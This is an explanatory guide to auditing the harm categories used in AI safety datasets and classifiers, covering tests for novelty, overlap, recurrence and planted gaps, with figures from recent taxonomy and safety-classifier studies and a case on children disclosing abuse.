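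Asking reviewers directly whether a category is new doesn't work well, whether the reviewers are people or models. In *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), GPT-4o and two people judged the novelty of generated categories. The model's kappa with each person was 0.17 and 0.23, and the two people agreed with each other about as poorly. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), models judging whole taxonomies matched people about as closely as people matched each other, but that level of agreement doesn't make a model reliable on novelty, where people barely agree. It is safer to have annotators label prompts and to work out from the labels whether the category adds anything.

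High agreement doesn't make a category correct. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, built a system that writes a taxonomy of an AI agent's failures from records of its work. Four models then label up to five batches of new records using the taxonomy. The system accepts the taxonomy once the models' average kappa reaches 0.75 and the taxonomy covers enough of the failures. Otherwise, the system merges overlapping categories, adds missing ones or redraws unclear boundaries, and tries again.

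Cemri and colleagues point out that passing this check shows only that the models can apply the taxonomy consistently, so they also compared the models' labels with those of four human experts on 117 records. Agreement (kappa) was 0.68 with the generated taxonomy and 0.52 with one that people had written for those records. Both figures are for broad areas of failure, so a single category within an area could still be unreliable.

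### Overlap with existing categories

To test whether categories are distinct, the auditor lets annotators give each prompt every label that applies. Suppose they read 100 prompts from each candidate category with at least 100. If 85 of the financial prompts also receive the label "fraud", the auditor should probably merge the two categories or tighten the definition of fraud.

"Urgent requests" might overlap just as much, but across fraud, weapons, drugs and medical advice. This suggests that urgency belongs on a separate axis.

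*Shieldstral* (2026), which describes a safety classifier, sets two useful rules for lists of harm categories. Neighboring categories must not overlap, and they must differ by type of harm, not severity. A candidate called "extreme violence" would break the second rule, so the auditor should record it on a severity axis instead.

### Six taxonomies that passed the usual checks

Overlap is easy to miss when a model judges categories one at a time. Chellingi, G and Bagal (2026), in *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies*, compared six taxonomies of customer feedback, not alignment data. They used three for each of two feedback sets, which had 1,940 and 5,000 records: the product's existing taxonomy, as a reference, and two that an AI coding agent generated in separate runs.

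A model judge found few faults in any of them. It rated 97% to 100% of names as matching their descriptions and at least 92% of categories as sitting under a suitable parent. The generated taxonomies also covered more of the terms in the products' documentation than the references did.

Chellingi and colleagues then measured each taxonomy as a whole, without a model judge. They counted how many lowest-level category names repeated the full name of a category above, and how many records fell into more than one top-level branch.

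| Taxonomy | Lowest-level names that repeat a higher one | Records in several top-level branches |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller set, reference | 13.9% | 19.8% |
| Smaller set, first run | 97.7% | 49.8% |
| Smaller set, second run | 100% | 76.4% |
| Larger set, reference | 2.9% | 19.3% |
| Larger set, first run | 97.7% | 34.7% |
| Larger set, second run | 100% | 39.3% |

In the second run on the smaller set, all 158 categories at one level had exactly one subcategory, so the extra level added no distinctions. That taxonomy also had the most overlap between branches, and it covered product terms better than any other taxonomy for the same feedback. An auditor can easily raise coverage by adding a category for every term, which is a reason not to reward auditors for the number of gaps they fill.

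The comparison with the references is unfair because an in-house system built them with checks similar to the new measurements, on different infrastructure and without a matching budget. The researchers also work at Enterpret, a customer-feedback company, and outsiders can't recompute the results because the data is private. The two runs on the smaller set are a better comparison because they used the same agent and instructions, but their overlap differed by 27 points.

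Neither measurement proves that a taxonomy is bad. A long name that repeats its parent's may be clear to an annotator, and a customer can complain about price and reliability in one message. Chellingi and colleagues didn't test whether the taxonomies with less overlap helped anyone work better. The lesson for auditors is to measure overlap on real prompts as well as asking a judge whether two definitions sound different.

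### Prompts that come back

A cluster may come from a single writer, so the auditor should settle the category's definition before looking for matches in prompts from later dates or other writers.

*Investigating Developer-Reported Software Security Testing Challenges* (2026) follows this plan for programmers' questions. The researchers built a taxonomy from questions posted up to August 2025, then tried to place later questions without adding categories. Their score is the percentage of later questions that fit at least one existing subcategory. It measures the taxonomy as a whole, so it can be high even if one category never appears again. To test a proposed category, the auditor should count the later examples that match that category.

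How many matches to expect depends on how common the candidate is. Reckless financial advice makes up about 5% of the invented dataset, so 1,000 fresh prompts from a similar source should contain about 50 examples. If they contain none, that is strong evidence against the candidate. The eight prompts about wills make up only 0.08%, so 1,000 fresh prompts would have a 45% chance of containing none. The auditor would need about 3,700 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

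### A difference to training or evaluation

Suppose annotators have labeled 1,500 prompts as fraud, but 450 of them are really requests for reckless financial advice. A model complies with 10% of the actual fraud requests and 70% of the financial ones. The audit reports only the combined rate of 28%, which hides a serious weakness on the financial requests, so separating the two categories changes what the developer should fix.

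*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested safety classifiers on rules from several platforms. On Instagram's rules, the classifiers' average F1 score was 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for identity misrepresentation. If a taxonomy combined these two categories, the classifiers would get a single mediocre score, which would hide how much better they do on hate speech.

An auditor can also train a classifier without the candidate category's prompts, then measure its accuracy on them. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) did this with four risk topics. On three of them, the classifier did about as well as with full training, presumably because it had learned general signs of a harmful request. On copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%. By this test, copyright deserves its own training examples more than the other three topics.

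The largest gains come from a company's own product. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety classifier that the security company Sangfor updates when it finds new threats in customers' traffic. A program groups unusual conversations and sends each group to human reviewers once it reaches 30 conversations. The reviewers decide whether the group shows a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask, or noise. Three of the updates added new categories of harm.

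| Category | F1 before any updates | F1 after adding the category |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 22 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 99 |

These results show that finding a gap and filling it with data can help a great deal, but not that the classifier needed a separate label. Each update also added new examples, which the company could have filed under an existing category. Aegis 2.0's finer categories brought a small and inconsistent gain over a version with the same examples, which is a better guide to what labels add by themselves.

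### Rejecting, merging or moving a candidate

The test that a candidate fails usually indicates what to do with it.

| Result | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers still disagree after a rewrite | "Bad intentions" | Reject |
| Most prompts fit one existing category | "Fake bank emails" | Merge with fraud |
| Prompts fit many categories but share another quality | "Urgent requests" | Move to another axis |
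| Nothing similar appears in a large enough fresh sample | Five prompts from one writer | Reject, unless the harm is severe |
| Separating the prompts changes no result | Novels and song lyrics | Merge into one copyright category |

The definition and examples of a rejected category may still be worth recording, so that the auditor doesn't have to start again if similar prompts appear next year.

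### How to run a planted-gap test

The five tests apply to candidates that a method has already found. To estimate what the method misses, an auditor can create a gap on purpose. Suppose the auditor chooses privacy violations, which has 400 prompts in the invented dataset:

1. Save the list of 400 prompts as an answer key.
2. Delete the category, including any mention of it in the other definitions.
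3. Have annotators who don't know the old taxonomy relabel the whole dataset with the eleven remaining categories and "other".
4. Run the discovery method exactly as in a real audit, without telling the reviewers what is missing.
5. Compare the candidates with the answer key.

Relabeling is essential because moving all 400 prompts straight into "other" would mean assuming that annotators recognize every unmapped prompt. At the 30% sensitivity from earlier, annotators would put only 120 there and the rest under categories such as harassment and cybercrime.

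Suppose the method proposes nine candidates. One contains 110 prompts, of which 99 (90%) come from the answer key. The method has found the missing category, but only 25% of the hidden prompts. Three other candidates, covering copyright, reckless financial advice and pressure over wills, are real gaps that nobody planted, so the auditor shouldn't count them as errors. The remaining five fail the validation tests and count as false proposals.

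One deletion is little evidence of how well the method works, so the auditor should repeat the test for all twelve categories. If the method finds nine of them, its recovery rate is 75%, with a plausible range from about 43% to 95%. When several categories are missing at once, the auditor should match each candidate with at most one of them. Otherwise, a single vague candidate such as "harmful requests" could count as finding them all.

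The auditor can also vary the number of prompts in the hidden category. If the method finds a category with 400 prompts but never finds one cut down to eight, its failure to find other small categories is very weak evidence that there are none. *AllotNet* (2026) cites proofs that no method can recover some planted patterns below a certain strength.

### Planted gaps in safety data

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) report the closest published test on safety data in *ProGuard*. They removed half the categories at random from several safety taxonomies, including those of Aegis 2.0 and OpenAI's moderation data. Models then had to decide whether each unsafe item fitted a remaining category and, if it didn't, name the missing category. The table gives an F1 score for detecting that an item didn't fit and a score for how close the suggested name was to the true one, both out of 100.

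| Model | Noticing, Aegis 2.0 | Noticing, OpenAI | Naming, Aegis 2.0 | Naming, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 28 | 16 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 34 | 1 | 9 |
| ProGuard-7B | 64 | 68 | 20 | 29 |

Yu and colleagues found that the two general models tended to force items into the remaining categories. ProGuard, which they had trained to notice missing categories, partly on text from Aegis, did much better. But if half the items belonged to deleted categories, a model that always answered "none" would score about 67. ProGuard's results are therefore less impressive than they look, though it also had to recognize which items still fit the remaining categories.

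The test covers only part of an audit. Each model judged one item at a time, so the results don't show whether a reviewer could combine a model's suggestions into a usable category. Newer models may also do better than the ones tested.

Researchers have also planted patterns in preference data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) generated sets of 30 preference pairs from three known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, and tried to recover the principles from the choices. The recovered principles often closely matched the originals. But each pair followed one simple rule, while real annotators may weigh several considerations at once.

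*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) used more realistic material, embeddings of real response pairs from PRISM. The researchers removed the existing preference along one direction and planted two groups of users with opposite preferences. They did this because finding no pattern in real data could mean that none exists or that the method missed it. Recovering a planted pattern makes a miss less likely, but only for patterns of a similar kind and strength. The planted preference can also apply to every topic, so the test is closer to planting an axis than a category.

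### Why a deleted category is easier to find

A category such as privacy violations was on the list because somebody had already noticed it, defined it and collected examples. A language model has probably also been trained on other taxonomies that include it. After the deletion, the other definitions may still leave a clear gap where the category was. An unknown category, by contrast, may have vague boundaries and only a few examples.

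*Towards Automated Error Discovery* (Petrak, Tran and Gurevych, 2025) shows how much tidiness matters. It uses one method to find hidden categories both in what users want from an assistant and in what goes wrong in a chatbot's replies.

| Hidden categories | Accuracy on items from them |
|---|---|
| User requests, three datasets | 69% to 83% |
| Chatbot errors, FEDI-Error | 22% to 34% |
| Chatbot errors, Soda-Eval | 30% to 39% |
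| Chatbot errors, ABCEval | 50% to 68% |

Requests to a bank tend to have clear subjects. The error types overlap more. For example, one dataset has separate categories for ignoring a request and ignoring an expectation. Missing kinds of harm may overlap more like the errors do. As with GLEAN, even these figures depend on giving the method the number of categories.

Hidden categories are also harder to find when they resemble known ones. In *DeepTaxon* (2026), a study of images, one standard detector recognized 92.9% of aircraft as outside the species it had learned, but only 9.2% of unfamiliar butterflies. Reckless financial advice poses the same problem because it looks so much like fraud. An auditor should therefore delete categories that closely resemble others as well as distinctive ones.

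Deleting only one category at a time may also make the method look better than it is. *MOSLD-Bench* (Costache, Dragomir and colleagues, 2026) started with four known topics in each of twelve languages and added hidden ones in three stages. In English, the accuracy of one version of the paper's method fell from 73% to 52% and then 43%. On Turkish news, it did slightly worse than a classifier that never looked for new topics.

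A blind rediscovery test doesn't require deleting anything. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built a taxonomy of AI harms from social media posts without consulting existing ones, then compared it with MIT's. The new taxonomy fully covered 13 of MIT's entries, partly covered 8 and missed 3. However, MIT's taxonomy may have been in the language model's training data, and a harm missing from both taxonomies would not affect the score. Clio's reconstruction of synthetic chats has a similar limitation, since its answer key also came from a list.

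### ReLTEx and the problem of plausible additions

A method can produce sensible categories without finding the missing ones. *ReLTEx*, a system for expanding taxonomies, provides unusually clear evidence of this. Ghamlouch and Alam (2026), in *ReLTEx*, combined a generator with a validator:

1. For each category, a language model sees its name, the categories above it and its existing subcategories, and proposes five more.
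2. A small classifier scores each proposal. The team trained it on correct placements from the taxonomy and on deliberate mistakes, such as swapping a category with its parent.
3. The system keeps proposals that score at least 0.90.

The system never reads any data, so this is a form of list-only review. Ghamlouch and Alam tested the system by hiding 20% of the entries in two general taxonomies, one about the environment and the other Schema.org, which classifies things described on web pages. They hid only lowest-level entries and always left at least one sibling as a clue. Three people also rated samples of the accepted proposals.

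| | Environment | Schema.org |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden entries recovered exactly | 29% to 44% | 11% to 23% |
| Hidden entries recovered, counting similar names | 41% to 53% | 19% to 32% |
| Proposals that people judged correctly placed | 96% to 98% | 90% to 100% |

The ranges cover four small language models. The raters agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.70 (a measure of agreement among more than two raters). They were probably right to approve the proposals, since a proposal can be valid even if it doesn't match a hidden entry. But an auditor who relied on those ratings would think the system was nearly perfect, although it missed more than half of the hidden entries.

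In one comparison on the environment taxonomy, the system recovered 35% of hidden entries when the trained classifier decided which proposals to keep and 15% when a language model decided. The language model rejected many good proposals along with the bad ones. Showing the generator the full taxonomy instead of only the nearby categories reduced recovery from 35% to 12%.

An auditor could correct most of the errors that got past the classifier. It accepted "tattoo studio" although "tattoo parlor" was already there, so the two should be merged. It also accepted "bank transfer" as a kind of payment card, so "bank transfer" should be moved elsewhere in the taxonomy. When the team let the system keep expanding its own additions, the environment taxonomy grew from 211 entries to 4,883, which is too many for anyone to maintain in an audit, even if every one were valid.

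### What a new category costs

After a category is added, annotators have to reread the prompts that might belong to it. For reckless financial advice, that includes all 1,500 prompts labeled fraud. If the company also trains a classifier on the labels, it needs new examples. Ming and colleagues report that automation reduced this work to about 16 hours per new category, including two hours of human effort, compared with 40 to 90 hours before.

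Results from different versions of the taxonomy also stop being comparable. When the 450 financial prompts are moved out of the fraud category, its count drops from 1,500 to 1,050, and the rate at which the model goes along with fraud requests drops from 28% to 10%. A reader who compared the two reports might think the developers had fixed the model. To prevent this, the auditor can number the versions, publish a table of which categories changed, and report at least one set of results under both taxonomies.

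Public standards also make comparisons between organizations easier. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) bases its seven categories on a standard list of hazards for this reason. An auditor who needs an extra category can add it as a subcategory of a standard one, so that the totals still match.

Finer categories also contain fewer examples. According to the same paper, public data has little on self-harm, so keeping it separate leaves the classifier with less to learn from. Smaller categories also make evaluation less precise. With 150 prompts and a refusal rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, but splitting the prompts into five categories of 30 raises it to about 18 points for each category.

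Each new category adds a boundary that annotators can disagree about, as the four models did when they sorted relationship posts into 70 categories. After each addition, the auditor should recalculate kappa for the neighboring categories. Adding a category for financial advice could improve agreement about fraud if it is clearly defined, but a vague definition would make both categories harder to apply consistently.

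### A rare category with severe consequences

A minimum of 30 examples would rule out a category for the eight prompts about pressuring a relative, however much harm the answers could do. Frequency is a poor test for a harm that developers want to prevent even once, as with requests about biological weapons.

Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, describe such a case. A child who asks for homework help may mention in passing that an adult at home has hurt them. Egal and Taskin examined 174 categories in 17 safety taxonomies and child-safety benchmarks. Of the 144 with clear enough definitions, 104 described the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's situation or the effect on the user. None covered a child reporting that another person had harmed them. Child abuse appeared often, but as something a model must not encourage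 or depict.

They also wrote five sample conversations and tried them on six chatbots. None of the 30 responses included the kind of open, gentle follow-up question that child interviewers recommend. When a child described a friend being abused and asked how to keep it secret, all six chatbots recognized the harm. They did much worse when children mentioned their own injuries or distress in passing. The test was small and the two researchers scored it themselves, but it suggests that leaving out the category has practical consequences.

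A strong objection to adding a rare category is that it produces many false alarms. Suppose one message in 10,000 reveals abuse, and a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Among a million messages, it would catch 90 real cases and raise 9,999 false alarms. Egal and Taskin warn that unnecessary reports could burden families, and that telling a parent could endanger the child if the parent is the abuser.

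Those are reasons to be careful about automatic reporting, but they don't justify leaving the category out of an evaluation dataset, where developers control the mix of examples. They could ask child-protection specialists to write 100 disclosures and 100 ordinary complaints about parents, then test whether a model responds well to both. Newcomers could use the same examples to try out the definition and check whether the category overlaps with others.

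If auditors exempted every imaginable disaster from the frequency test, the taxonomy would soon fill with speculative categories. An auditor can ask for evidence of severity from outside the dataset, such as a documented case or the judgment of people who deal with the harm. The proposed category should also call for a response that the existing categories don't require. A child's report of abuse meets that condition, because a model that treats the message as prohibited content and refuses to discuss it could make things worse.
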